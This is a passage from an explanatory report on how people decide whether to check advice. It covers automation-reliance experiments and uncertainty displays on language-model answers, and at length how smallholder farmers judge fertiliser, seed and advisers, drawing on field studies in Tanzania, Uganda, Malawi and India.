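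The conflict with *Click Or Skip* is smaller than it looks, because "inconsistent" can mean that individual errors are unpredictable or that the error rate changes. In the contract experiment, nobody could predict which contract would hide a charge, but the chance of one was always 10 percent. Reliability was therefore constant, much like that of the automatic system that always caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions. In both cases, people faced occasional errors at a steady rate and didn't check enough. Those who stayed alert in the flight simulation had a system whose error rate kept changing.

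People's reliance on a few remembered cases can explain only part of this. Someone who recalled five malfunctions would remember no failure by the system about 51 percent of the time with the better constant system, but only about 6 percent of the time with the worse one. If people judged the systems this way, they should have watched the worse one much more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between the two, but with 24 people divided among four versions of the task, they could easily have missed a real difference.

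Another explanation, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, is that people form a view of a device when they first use it and never reconsider that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. They keep reassessing a device whose behaviour changes. If this is right, people may stop checking even a poor adviser, as long as its error rate is steady. A dealer who gets one answer in eight wrong every year would be checked less than one who has good seasons and bad ones.

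### A single failure in a long run

Real automated systems seldom fail as often as those in the early experiments did, so later studies tested whether people notice a single failure in a long run of good performance. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. In that time the system missed one target, which 34 percent of participants noticed, and raised one false alarm, which 67 percent noticed. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives people no cue to check.

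Participants who failed to notice a mistake trusted the system more afterwards, and those who noticed one trusted it less. This is direct evidence for the assumption in Biswas's simulation that people count an answer as right if it caused no visible trouble. But the experiment had no comparison group with a less reliable system, so it doesn't show that the system's near-perfect reliability caused people to miss the mistakes.

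Expectations also matter. For *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) simulated air traffic control with an automatic system that missed one potential collision. They told participants in advance how reliable to expect the system to be, and the failure came when that expected reliability was either high or low. Participants caught the failure more often when they expected low reliability. Their trust rose as the session went on without a failure, whatever they had been told.

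In Trattner's model, a stated accuracy is equivalent to a number of past answers, so we can use the model to estimate how long such a warning might last. Suppose someone hears that an assistant is right 80 percent of the time and gives this the weight of ten answers. After ten right answers in a row, they will expect it to be right 90 percent of the time, and after 40 they will expect 96 percent. If they had given the warning the weight of 40 answers, they would expect only 90 percent after 40 right answers. So the warnings that worked in the air traffic simulation might fade over months of correct answers.

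The same experiment gives some evidence against the idea that people who monitor less are simply using their time better. Bowden and colleagues' participants reported a lighter workload with the automatic system but felt more disengaged, and they did no better at the tasks they still performed by hand. If they had been saving attention for more valuable work, their performance on those tasks should have improved.

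The evidence is weaker for advice than for automatic control. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compares people with a more reliable automated adviser to people with a less reliable one.

When the adviser showed a lot of information about its reasoning, people in this experiment rejected its wrong advice somewhat less often if the adviser was usually right. But across both levels of information, the adviser's reliability had no significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

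Noticing a failure may not be enough to change what people do. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews experiments by Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automatic aid. Students used the aid no less after it failed, and in a later experiment a third of pilots kept using it the whole time it was failing. Gawron also describes a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring. Some apparent effects of error patterns may therefore depend on who is monitoring.

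### Errors that look like right answers

People can target wrong answers for checking only if those answers look doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tests this with people who made decisions using a language model's answers and could follow links or search the internet. When the answers gave no sign of uncertainty, people checked the wrong ones no more than the right ones.

Some displays of uncertainty led people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. When the system gave an uncertainty level for the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. When it marked uncertainty about the relations within an answer, they clicked on links for 20 percent of wrong answers and 12 percent of right ones. Marking uncertainty on single words or parts of words made no significant difference.

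Many users have to rely on their own suspicions to decide what to check. In the survey behind *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some people said they look for suspicious results and check those. This saves effort but misses errors that look plausible. A farmer will check a chatbot's advice to spray maize with cooking oil, but probably won't check a plausible dose for the wrong product. As models improve, obvious mistakes may disappear first. Users who wait for something suspicious would then check less and less, and the remaining errors would be the ones they are least able to notice.

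Surprising errors also seem to lower people's confidence in a system more than expected ones do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when it failed at an easy task than when it failed at a hard one. An AI that fails only on hard questions may therefore keep its users' confidence longer than one that makes the same number of mistakes on easy questions. That confidence is misplaced for users who ask mainly hard questions.

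A second source helps little if it is wrong in the same cases as the first, as when neighbours have heard the same recording. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines air traffic simulations in which people had two automatic aids, one of which did more of the work. Having both could help when the more powerful aid failed and the simpler one remained reliable, but could do harm when both failed.

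### Habits that pay off now and then

Research on conditioning, the process by which rewards strengthen a behaviour, leads to a prediction that seems to rival the small-sample account. A behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time fades more slowly once the rewards stop than one that was rewarded every time. According to Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, the usual explanation is that animals rewarded only some of the time learn about going unrewarded. The alternative is that animals can more easily detect that rewards have stopped if the rewards had been frequent. The paper's experiments favour the usual explanation.

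Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, tested this with five adults who pressed buttons for points. On one visit, every press of a certain button earned points. On another, a press earned points only after a varying wait that averaged ten seconds. After 20 minutes, the points stopped, but participants could keep pressing for another 40 minutes. Most pressed the button more persistently if it had earned points only occasionally. One participant kept pressing all three buttons with no clear decline after the occasional points, but largely abandoned the button that had earned points after the visit when every press earned them.

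Catching an error rewards a user for checking advice, and getting a good answer rewards them for relying on it. An adviser that is wrong one time in ten therefore rewards both behaviours intermittently, but rewards reliance far more often.

The conditioning account implies that a history of occasional errors could make both checking and reliance harder to give up. It predicts that a farmer who has caught a dealer's mistake in about one of every ten checks will keep checking through a long run of good advice, having learned that such a run can end in a mistake. It also predicts that a farmer whose previous dealer was wrong every time will stop checking sooner after switching to an honest one. For reliance, it predicts that if the advice gets worse, users of an adviser who was right nine times in ten will stay longer than users of one who was never wrong, because they have always seen good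 answers follow a bad one.

The small-sample account implies that checking won't last long enough for this to matter, but the two accounts cover different periods. Conditioning experiments measure how long a behaviour lasts after its rewards stop, whereas Roth and colleagues measured how often people checked while checks were still catching errors. Occasional catches might give people too little reason to check often, yet still make the habit fade more slowly once the catches stop.

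Pressing a button was also less of a burden than checking. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiment, someone who pressed the button once a second would have earned points on roughly one press in ten, about as often as a check was worthwhile in the contract experiment. Yet people kept pressing, while checking fell below half. This is probably because pressing took almost no effort and the other buttons never earned points, whereas skipping the check left people a point better off on nine trials in ten. If so, occasionally catching an error could keep people doing a quick check, such as glancing at a label, but not one that takes an hour. This is an inference, since neither team varied the effort or points a habit required after its rewards had stopped, and five people pressing buttons are weak evidence for predictions about advice.

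### Frequency, clustering, visibility and competing work

The table sorts these findings by four conditions and marks which cells are based on evidence and which on inference. All the evidence comes from laboratory tasks or online experiments, and some of it is about monitoring a machine rather than checking advice.

| Condition | Checking or monitoring falls | Checking or monitoring holds up |
|---|---|---|
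| Frequency of errors | Evidence: with a loss on one trial in ten, Roth and colleagues found that people checked 41 percent of the time, although checking paid on average. | Inference: errors are so common that most checks catch one. Parasuraman and colleagues found no benefit from a higher failure rate, which counts against this. |
| Clustering of errors | Evidence: with a constant failure rate and other work to do, people missed more failures, as Parasuraman and colleagues found. | Evidence: people caught more failures when the rate alternated every ten minutes. Inference: they keep checking a topic on which they know errors cluster. |
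| Visibility of errors | Evidence: without signs of uncertainty, people in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* checked wrong answers no more than right ones. Inference: checking doesn't return if errors never come to light. | Evidence: some displays of uncertainty led people to check wrong answers more than right ones. Seeing every loss afterwards was not enough in Roth and colleagues' contract experiment. |
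| Competing work | Evidence: people who also had to steer and manage fuel missed more failures of a constant system than of a changing one. | Evidence: people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently with either system. |

No experiment here varies all four conditions together, so their combined effect is also inferred. A smallholder who buys from the same dealer each season probably meets several of the conditions in the left-hand column at once. The dealer's errors may be occasional and come at a steady rate, an overdose leaves no trace in the field, and the farmer has planting and weeding to do. The table suggests that such a farmer will check little, but not how much less than a farmer in better conditions. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, while the farmer's experience lasts years.

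A programmer who uses a chatbot to write code can notice errors more easily, because faulty code often fails when it runs. The contract experiment suggests that this won't always be enough to keep people checking. If nine programs out of ten run without trouble, reading the code first will usually seem a waste of time, even if the tenth deletes a customer's records.

The clustering of errors is the least explored condition. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) used a simulated farm vehicle to study reliance on automation and observed that researchers had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed in time. Alternating a system's reliability every ten minutes produces only one kind of clustering. Advisers' errors may also cluster by topic, as with the dealer who is wrong only about a newly arrived pest.

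Whether users notice that kind of cluster may depend on which past cases they think of as similar. In Roth and colleagues' 2024 study, people who reacted most strongly to the latest outcome were no more likely than others to reject the protective recommendation. This fits the idea that people rely more on the past cases that seem most like the present one than on the most recent cases. Suppose a tenth of a farmer's pest questions are about the new pest, and the dealer answers half of those wrong and all the others right. If the farmer recalls five past questions about pests of any kind, the chance that the dealer got all of them right is 77 percent. If the farmer recalls five questions about the new pest, the chance is only 3 percent.

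## Why does a harvest seldom show whether seed or advice was good?

A farmer who follows a dealer's advice to plant new seed or spread fertiliser usually has to judge that advice by the harvest. But rain, soil, pests and the farmer's own work also affect the harvest, so a poor one doesn't prove that the seed, fertiliser or advice was bad.

### How much a farmer can learn from one harvest

In an invented example, a field yields an average of 10 bags of maize with good fertiliser and 8 with bad. Luck moves each harvest up or down with a standard deviation of 3 bags, so about two thirds of harvests fall within 3 bags of the average. A farmer buys fertiliser from a dealer with no idea whether it is good, and harvests 8 bags. That is the average for bad fertiliser, but a field with good fertiliser also yields 8 bags or fewer about one year in four.

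The farmer can judge the fertiliser by comparing how likely this harvest would be with each kind. If harvests follow a bell curve, a harvest of 8 bags is e^((8−10)²/(2×3²)), or 1.25, times as likely with bad fertiliser as with good. If the odds were even before the harvest, they are now 1.25 to 1 that the fertiliser is bad, a probability of about 56 percent.

Suppose the fertiliser is bad and the farmer wants odds of 20 to 1 that it is bad before accusing the dealer. Thirteen harvests of 8 bags each multiply the odds by about 18, and 14 multiply them by about 22, so it takes 13 or 14 harvests on average, or about seven years with two seasons a year. After 14 harvests, nearly half of farmers will still be below 20 to 1, and about 11 percent will have a record that favours the conclusion that the fertiliser is good.

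These figures are for a farmer who reasons perfectly, knows both averages, never forgets a harvest and always gets fertiliser of the same quality. The number of harvests needed rises with the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 bags, three or four harvests would be enough, but with one of 6 bags, the farmer would need about 54.

Neighbours who buy from the same dealer could pool their results, but one drought can ruin every harvest that year, so 14 harvests from one year are weaker evidence than harvests from 14 years. They would learn more by comparing their fields with those of neighbours who bought elsewhere, since the drought would hit both groups.

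Advice is harder to judge than a single product because one recommendation often depends on another. *The complexity of multidimensional learning in agriculture* (2024) gives two examples from agronomy. The best number of seeds per hole depends on whether the variety is improved, and planting in lines is valuable when the farmer applies fertiliser. A farmer who plants in lines but can't afford fertiliser may see little benefit and decide the advice was wrong. An adviser also answers different questions from season to season, so even 14 harvests may not test the same advice twice.

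### How misattribution keeps wrong beliefs alive

Real farmers may do worse than the perfect reasoner because of misattribution, which means blaming or crediting the wrong cause for an outcome. Hoel, Michelson and colleagues (2024), in *Misattribution prevents learning*, use it to explain why East African farmers believe that much of their local fertiliser is fake or diluted, although several studies have found that nearly all of it is good. In their model, good and bad fertiliser can lead to the same harvest, so a farmer can mistake bad luck or bad management for bad fertiliser. In their simulations, this hinders learning even after many uses. Economists call something an experience good if buyers learn its quality by using it, and a credence good if using it isn't enough. Hoel and colleagues argue that fertiliser is a credence good.

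One of the four, Ben Norton, had developed a version of the model in a master's thesis, *Ambiguity and Credence Quality* (Norton, 2020). The farmer in the thesis thinks that every bag of fertiliser is either good or bad and watches the harvests of neighbours who use it. The farmer concludes that a bag was bad if the harvest is below a certain level and good if it is above a higher level, and ignores any harvest in between.

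The invented example shows why more experience doesn't correct this. Suppose all the fertiliser for sale is good, but the farmer blames bad fertiliser for any harvest below 7 bags and credits good fertiliser for the rest. About 16 percent of harvests will be below 7 bags, so the farmer will come to believe about 16 percent of the fertiliser is bad. Each season will make the farmer surer of that wrong number, whereas the perfect reasoner would get closer to the truth.

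In Norton's main simulation, the farmer watched 52 fertiliser users for 25 seasons and blamed bad fertiliser for the worst 15 percent of harvests. All the fertiliser was good, but the farmer ended up believing that about 24 percent of it was bad. Norton then tried several remedies:

| Change to the simulation | Share of fertiliser the farmer finally believed was bad |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| Half as many fertiliser users again to learn from | 23.8% |
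| A campaign that removed the farmer's most pessimistic starting beliefs | 23.7% |
| Advice fitted to each plot, so that the farmer blamed fertiliser for only the worst 10 percent of harvests | 17.9% |
| Education that ended misattribution | 1.3% |

The last result looks better than it is, because Norton's educated farmer still credits the fertiliser for good harvests but never blames it for bad ones. That farmer would conclude that nearly all fertiliser was good even in a market full of fakes. The simulation therefore shows how much harm misattribution does where fertiliser is good, but its version of education doesn't teach the farmer to tell good fertiliser from bad.

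Some evidence suggests that real farmers reason this way. An officer of Tanzania's fertiliser regulator told Norton about tobacco farmers who complained of fake fertiliser after their plants grew yellow and stunted. The officer tested the fertiliser and found it pure. Norton also compared a survey of about 1,300 Ugandan farmers with 30 years of rainfall records. Farmers thought a smaller share of the local fertiliser was good in places where rain had varied more, which presumably made harvests harder to interpret. But the comparison explained only about 2 percent of the variation in their beliefs, and Norton notes that these places may differ in other ways.

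Farmers' distrust of fertiliser can't come only from misjudging their own harvests. Norton surveyed 348 maize farmers in Tanzania's Morogoro region, who believed on average that a third of the fertiliser in their local market was bad. Only 34 percent of them had ever bought fertiliser. The rest must have got their suspicions elsewhere, perhaps from neighbours who had misjudged a harvest or from rumour. Hope Michelson's research team found that newspaper reports of fake fertiliser in Tanzania also relied on rumours.

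High expectations may make misattribution worse. Norton's farmers expected locally bought fertiliser to more than double their yields, from 834 to 1,746 kilograms of maize an acre. Such hopes come partly from fertiliser companies' trial plots, which have the best seed and management. In *Learning with Misattribution of Reference Dependence*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) model people who mistake their disappointment or delight for a sign of quality. A farmer who was promised 12 bags and harvests 10 would think less of the fertiliser, although 10 is a normal harvest with good fertiliser. Pleasant surprises have the opposite effect. But if people feel losses more strongly than gains, they end up too pessimistic, and their pessimism grows as their results vary more.

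### Good fertiliser that looked bad

The Tanzanian studies began after farmers told researchers they didn't buy fertiliser because it was fake. According to the University of Illinois' *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it*, Michelson, Anna Fairbairn and colleagues sent shoppers posing as farmers to 225 dealers in Morogoro. The shoppers bought more than 600 samples of three fertilisers, and laboratories in Kenya and the United States found only a small percentage slightly below standard. For urea, the most common type, fewer than 1 percent of samples contained less than the required 46 percent nitrogen. Michelson wasn't surprised, because urea is so cheap that it would be hard to find anything cheaper to dilute it with.

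The researchers then showed urea to 165 farmers and asked what they would pay for it. The farmers offered about 50 percent more after hearing that a laboratory had tested it and found enough nutrients. Norton found a similar effect in an auction of three bags of urea. All three came from the same town and had passed a laboratory test, but Norton described only one as tested. Farmers bid 46 percent more for that bag than for the one described as local. Those who already believed all local fertiliser was good offered almost nothing extra for the tested bag.

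Farmers in the Michelson and Fairbairn study inspected fertiliser before buying it. According to IITA's *Research finds no basis for farmers’ negative perception*, they took caking, powder, dirt, insects and discolouration as signs of poor nutrient content. More than 30 percent of the samples had such faults, usually from poor storage and transport, but their nutrients were fine. The check failed because farmers needed to know the nitrogen content and could see only dirt and clumps. Checking may have been worse than not checking, since it gave them a new reason to distrust good fertiliser.

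### A trial that published the test results

If farmers can't learn fertiliser quality from harvests or appearance, someone could tell them. Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (2024), in *Restoring Trust*, tested this approach in the same region. They randomly chose half of 100 markets, gave the dealers there posters and pamphlets saying the urea in their market had tested as good, and held meetings with the same message in nearby villages. The message came from Sokoine University of Agriculture, well known in the region for its work with farmers. The other markets received the same information a year later.

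The study covered 148 villages. Beforehand, 77 percent of farmers had some concern about urea, and on average they expected two bags in ten to be bad. The researchers interviewed 1,479 farmers in early 2019 and reached 995 of them by phone later that year, after one main growing season.

| Outcome | Effect of the information |
|---|---|
| Bags of urea that farmers expected to be bad, out of ten | 0.6 fewer, a fall of 30 percent |
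| Share of farmers with any concern | 10 percentage points lower, a fall of 12 percent |
| Share of farmers who bought urea | 10 percentage points higher, a rise of 27 percent |
| Fertiliser used per acre | 5.6 kilograms more, a rise of 46 percent |
| Maize yield | No detectable change |

Most of the extra buyers were new to fertiliser. The researchers found no effect on yields, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because they measured yields in only 29 villages and some farmers may have used the urea on other crops.

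The farmers may have answered partly out of politeness to the researchers, whose university had just told them the urea was good. The shops' sales records could help test this, but they are inconclusive. A standard analysis found no significant rise in urea sales. A second method, better suited to data with a few very large sellers, estimated a rise of almost 5 percent, with a 90 percent probability that sales had increased.

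After the meetings, more than half of the farmers in the informed villages still had concerns. Disagreement within those villages grew, because some people changed their minds and others didn't. The doubters may have been right to doubt, because the test results were from 2015 and 2016, about three years earlier. But the researchers told dealers that they would test again, and Norton reports that a smaller round in 2019 also found good urea.

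Hoel and colleagues conclude from their model that governments should pursue quality assurance for products like fertiliser. Norton warned that a certificate could backfire by raising farmers' expectations, which would make them more disappointed by an ordinary harvest and more likely to blame the fertiliser. The trial supports quality assurance in the short run, but Michelson and colleagues followed farmers for only one season. To test Norton's warning, someone would have to ask the same farmers again after a drought.

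Before the trial, farmers who had bought fertiliser in the past worried less about its quality than those who never had. This is some evidence that experience can correct these beliefs, since using fertiliser may have reassured them. But it may be that only the less suspicious farmers bought it in the first place, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

### Poor fertiliser and seed in Uganda

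Across the border in Uganda, farmers seem to have had good reason to be suspicious. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, bought 369 samples of urea from shops in two of the country's main maize regions. On average, the samples contained 31 percent less nitrogen than they should have, and none fully met the standard. The researchers also bought 30 samples of hybrid maize seed and grew them at research stations alongside genuine hybrid seed and farmers' own seed. The shop seed yielded about as much as an even mixture of the other two would.

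These shortfalls took away most of the benefit of buying fertiliser and seed. Bold and colleagues estimated that a farmer who used fertiliser and hybrid seed from the shops would earn an average return of 6.5 percent on the money spent, compared with about 84 percent with genuine products. Farmers could not judge the quality of urea by its price, because good and bad urea sold for about the same.

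We can use their figures to repeat the invented example's arithmetic for real fertiliser. On the research plots, a farmer comparing shop urea with what pure urea should yield would need about one harvest to reach odds of 20 to 1 against urea with no nitrogen, about three if half the nitrogen were missing, and about seven for urea of the average quality in the shops. Yields vary more on ordinary farms, so real farmers would probably need longer.

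This may explain which kinds of bad fertiliser survive in the market. Bold and colleagues built a similar but fuller model and found that farmers would quickly detect heavily diluted urea but would seldom become confident about moderate dilution, even after several seasons. Only 4 percent of shop samples had lost more than half of their nitrogen, while nearly all the others had lost between a tenth and a half. An honest dealer gains little in such a market because customers take too long to notice that the fertiliser is better.

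### How both findings can be true

The two findings come from different countries, and fertiliser quality can differ between countries even where farmers are equally poor at judging it. Ugandan farmers expected 38 percent of the nutrients to be missing, close to the true 31 percent, but farmers around the same trading centre disagreed widely, so the accurate average may not reflect learning. General suspicion of dealers would also have produced a roughly correct average in Uganda, just as it produced a wrong one in Tanzania. So neither farmers' distrust of fertiliser nor their continued buying is good evidence of its quality.

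Studies also disagree about fertiliser quality in Uganda. Norton cites later reports by the International Fertilizer Development Center and the International Food Policy Research Institute, published in 2018 and 2019, which found little or no poor fertiliser there. But in a follow-up study, Bold and colleagues tested 126 samples of a second fertiliser and found it diluted by about 26 percent on average. The market may have improved, or the teams may have sampled different shops or measured quality differently. *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, by Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg, lists the measurement of input quality among the main gaps in the evidence. If the 2018 and 2019 reports are right about the whole period, Uganda is another case of unjustified suspicion. Either way, farmers would still struggle to judge fertiliser by their harvests, because harvests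 vary so much.

### Trust that a harvest doesn't correct

The noise in harvests that prolongs unjust suspicion should also prolong unearned trust. In the invented example, a farmer who starts out 20 to 1 sure that a dealer's bad fertiliser is good needs 13 or 14 harvests on average to reach even odds, and about 27 to reach 20 to 1 that it's bad. Misattribution can help the dealer too, if the farmer credits the fertiliser with a harvest that was due to good rain.

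Bold and colleagues' model leads to the same prediction. Some of its simulated farmers have lucky harvests in their first few seasons with poor fertiliser and remain willing to pay the market price or more for it. The researchers didn't follow real farmers over several seasons to see whether luck had misled them.

Field studies have found misplaced trust. *What are farmers really planting?* compared what farmers in Pakistan believed they were growing with what was in their fields. The study looked at Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to resist certain insects. Some farmers wrongly believed they were growing it, and others wrongly believed they were not. Farmers who were wrong reported almost as much experience of growing Bt cotton as those who were right, 4.0 years against 4.3. *Estimating seed demand in the presence of market frictions* used an auction experiment in Nigeria and found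 that poor information about quality lowered farmers' demand for good seed and raised their demand for poor seed.

A farmer's false belief about seed may lead to a harvest that seems to confirm it. According to *Misperceiving and misreporting input quality*, farmers who thought they were growing an improved variety were more likely to use fertiliser and herbicide, whether or not they were right about the seed. If the extra fertiliser improves the harvest, they may credit the seed.

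The idea that noisy harvests sustain misplaced trust is an inference that none of these studies confirms. Extending it to advisers goes a step further, because the studies tested seed and fertiliser, not advice. The extension is plausible because a farmer usually judges a dealer's recommendation by the same harvest. If rain is good, mediocre advice on which seed to plant can look excellent, and the farmer never sees what the better seed would have yielded.

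Unjust suspicion of fertiliser could last longer than misplaced trust. A farmer who trusts bad fertiliser keeps buying it and gets a little more evidence every season, but one who wrongly distrusts good fertiliser may stop buying it, or never start, and then gets no evidence from their own fields. In the Tanzanian trial, 40 percent of farmers had never bought fertiliser, so even a perfect memory of past harvests would not have helped them judge it.

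## How do farmers come to rely on an adviser, and what do they do after an error?

A harvest seldom shows whether advice was good, so farmers need other reasons to rely on an adviser. In field experiments in Malawi and India, they followed neighbours who farmed as they did, copied methods they had watched on a nearby plot, and came to trust a service that phoned them every week. Those experiments gave farmers good advice, so they show how reliance begins but not what farmers do when the adviser is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from rainfall forecasts, which are sometimes wrong in ways everyone can see.

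### Neighbours and extension agents

*Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) compared three ways of spreading a new farming method in Malawi. The method was pit planting, or sowing in shallow pits that hold water, in dry districts and a kind of composting in wetter ones. Each extension agent in the sample was responsible for 2,450 households on average. In some villages, the agent taught the method directly. In others, the agent trained either one "lead farmer", who was better educated and had more land than most, or five "peer farmers", whom villagers had nominated as ordinary farmers.

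Half of the advisers of each type could earn a reward if enough villagers learned the method in the first year and used it in the second. An agent could win a bicycle, a lead farmer a bag of fertiliser, and each peer farmer a packet of seeds, worth up to about 80 dollars per village in total. A comparison group of 48 villages got no information about either method. After two years, the number of farmers using each method was higher than in those villages by the following percentage points:

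| Adviser | Pit planting, no reward | Pit planting, with reward | Composting, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | 2.2 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
| One lead farmer | About 0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Five peer farmers | 1.7 | 10.2 | 26.1 |

Without a reward, peer farmers achieved almost nothing because they hadn't learned the method themselves. They scored little better on a test of it than similar untrained farmers. With a reward, they scored about twice as high as untrained farmers, and 75 percent of households said the peer farmers had held a training session or demonstration, more than double the share without a reward.

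Villagers rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and more skilled than peer farmers, and talked to them more often. Yet peer farmers who were rewarded persuaded more people than lead farmers did, and the most persuasive were those whose farm size and use of inputs were closest to the listener's own.

BenYishay and Mobarak explain this with a model in which a farmer doesn't know how well a method will suit their land, and learns less from advice the more the adviser's farm differs from their own. Let σ² be the farmer's uncertainty before the advice, ρ the clarity of the advice, which takes effort to improve, and *d* the difference between the two farms. The uncertainty after the advice is 1/(1/σ² + ρ²/*d*²). The farmer adopts the method only if this remaining uncertainty is low enough. If all three quantities are 1, the advice halves the farmer's uncertainty. If *d* is 2 instead, the advice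 removes only a fifth of it, and the adviser would have to be twice as clear to halve it.

Adoption was still 23 points higher with rewarded peer farmers than with rewarded lead farmers when the researchers compared villages with similar numbers of advisers per household. This suggests that the gap was not only due to having five peer farmers rather than one lead farmer.

The rewards didn't damage the advisers' credibility either. Villagers rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and knowledgeable than unrewarded ones, and rated lead farmers about the same whether or not they were rewarded. Trusting rewarded advisers did no harm in the experiment because the advice was good. But advisers who are rewarded for each farmer they persuade are in a similar position to dealers who earn money from sales, and farmers who don't discount advice from someone with a stake in it could be misled by a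 dealer who sells a bad product.

### Results on a plot

Rewards also made peer farmers more likely to use the new method on their own land, where neighbours could look at the crop before trying the method themselves. BenYishay and Mobarak's measure of adoption includes both neighbours who checked the advice this way and those who relied on the peer farmer without looking at the crop.

In *How do farmers learn from extension services?*, Maertens, Michelson and Nourani (2021) argue that farmers in Malawi learn in two steps. Farmers first estimate what a method would yield, mainly from first-hand and local experience, and then decide how much effort to put into learning it. A farmer who expects little from a method may never learn enough to test it properly, which is another reason to think that seeing results matters.

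The evidence comes from a trial in 250 villages. *The effect of demonstration plots and the warehouse receipt system* (Maertens, Mhango and Michelson, 2020) describes the trial in more detail. The Clinton Development Initiative was promoting methods for improving soil, such as combining fertiliser with compost and rotating maize with soy. In randomly chosen villages, farmers formed clubs and received invitations to field days, where they could see the methods. Some clubs also ran a demonstration plot for a season.

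Farmers who ran a plot learned details such as which pesticide to use on soy and how much, and they planned to adopt more of the methods. Those invited only to field days learned much less. According to the University of Illinois' *Hands in the soil for tech adoption*, farmers learned more about methods that made a visible difference on the plot, especially if conditions there were similar to those on their own land.

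This fits the finding about peer farmers, but it is weaker evidence. The clubs that ran plots may have differed from the others to begin with, and farmers who plan to use a method may not go on to use it. A season on a plot also brings more contact with extension workers and more chances to see results, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

A demonstration plot can be a better test than a farmer's own harvest, because crops grown by the old and new methods can be compared side by side in the same weather. But the plot is only partly independent of the adviser, who may have supplied the seed and supervised the work. It also favours advice whose benefits are easy to see. A farmer who judges by appearance may ignore a method that improves the soil slowly, or approve an overdose of pesticide.

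Demonstration plots also cost much more than field days. The University of Illinois' *Data on Rural Farmers' Extension Learning Improves Technology Adoption* reports that the researchers suggest using field days to attract interest, then fewer plots for farmers who want to learn more.

### Input dealers

Farmers in India are far more likely to rely on dealers for advice than on extension agents. *Private Input Suppliers as Information Agents for Technology Adoption in Agriculture* (Dar, de Janvry and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a national survey in 2018 and 2019, 20 percent of farming households said they relied on dealers for technical advice, 23 percent on other farmers and 3.1 percent on extension agents. Dealers are usually local, and a farmer who needs seed has to visit one anyway.

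Dealers' advice can be poor. *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020) describes an audit of 36 dealerships in the Indian state of Gujarat. Dealers seldom fitted their advice to the farmer's particular pest problem, and they often recommended pesticides that had once worked but no longer killed the main cotton pests. The audit doesn't show whether they gave poor advice because they earned commissions or because their knowledge was out of date.

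Dar and colleagues tested what happens when dealers are better informed. They used Swarna-Sub1, a rice variety that yields more than others when a field floods and about the same when it doesn't. They randomly chose 36 areas in flood-prone districts of Odisha, another Indian state, and gave private dealers there seed and information. In 36 other areas, they gave the same amount of seed to the government extension service and helped it distribute samples, plant demonstration plots and hold field days. The dealers were therefore compared with a better extension service than farmers normally get.

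A year later, 9.8 percent of farmers in the dealers' areas were growing the new rice, compared with 6.3 percent in other areas, an increase of 56 percent. The additional growers were farmers whose land was most exposed to flooding and who therefore had the most to gain. Adoption more than doubled among them but didn't change among farmers at lower risk.

Two years after handing out the seed, Dar and colleagues sent secret shoppers to about 300 dealers to find out what they were telling customers. Dealers in areas that had received the seed were about 25 percent more likely to mention Swarna-Sub1 when asked about new varieties. This supports the idea that dealers' advice raised adoption, but adoption could also have risen because dealers gave the free seed to well-connected farmers who then told others. The dealers may also have been better connected themselves, since most of them also farm.

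Dealers' self-interest did little harm here, perhaps because they earned the same margin on every variety. Most of their seed came from a state corporation that fixed wholesale and retail prices. They could gain from recommending Swarna-Sub1 only if they sold more seed overall, now or later. A dealer who earns twice as much on one pesticide as on another has a reason to recommend the more profitable one whatever the pest, and this trial can't show how often dealers do this.

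A later experiment with dealers in the same areas shows that the prospect of sales changes their advice. A charity asked each dealer where to demonstrate a new variety, which farmers to choose and which seed to plant. It told some dealers that it would name them at the village meeting afterwards, and others that it wouldn't name them and would give the harvest away as seed, which would reduce demand at their shops. Dealers who expected publicity spent longer thinking about which farmers to recommend and more often suggested less common varieties. They also steered the demonstration towards their own customers by more often suggesting their own village and neighbours.

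Dar and colleagues suggest that dealers who see the same customers every season have to give good advice to keep them. This fits the finding that the effects on which seeds dealers stocked and how much seed local growers produced lasted up to four years. But dealers lose customers over bad advice only if the customers can recognise it. In a year without floods, Swarna-Sub1 performs about the same as other rice, so a farmer can't tell from the harvest whether the dealer's recommendation was good.

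Such a farmer has little reason to reject Swarna-Sub1 either. In Roth, Waldman and Erev's 2024 experiment, people turned against a recommendation that protected them from rare losses, because it usually earned a little less than the alternative. Swarna-Sub1 does not earn less in ordinary years, so a dealer may find it easier to recommend than a treatment that costs money every season.

### A phone service in Gujarat

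Cole and Fernando studied what happens when farmers get a new adviser with no products to sell. Their 2011–2013 trial included 1,200 cotton-growing households in 40 villages in Gujarat. They gave 800 households free access to Avaaj Otalo, a phone service that sent a recorded message every week about weather, pests and crops. Farmers could also call with a question and get a recorded answer from an agronomist. Cole and Fernando also offered half of the 800 households a yearly in-person training session. The other 400 households got neither the phone service nor the training.

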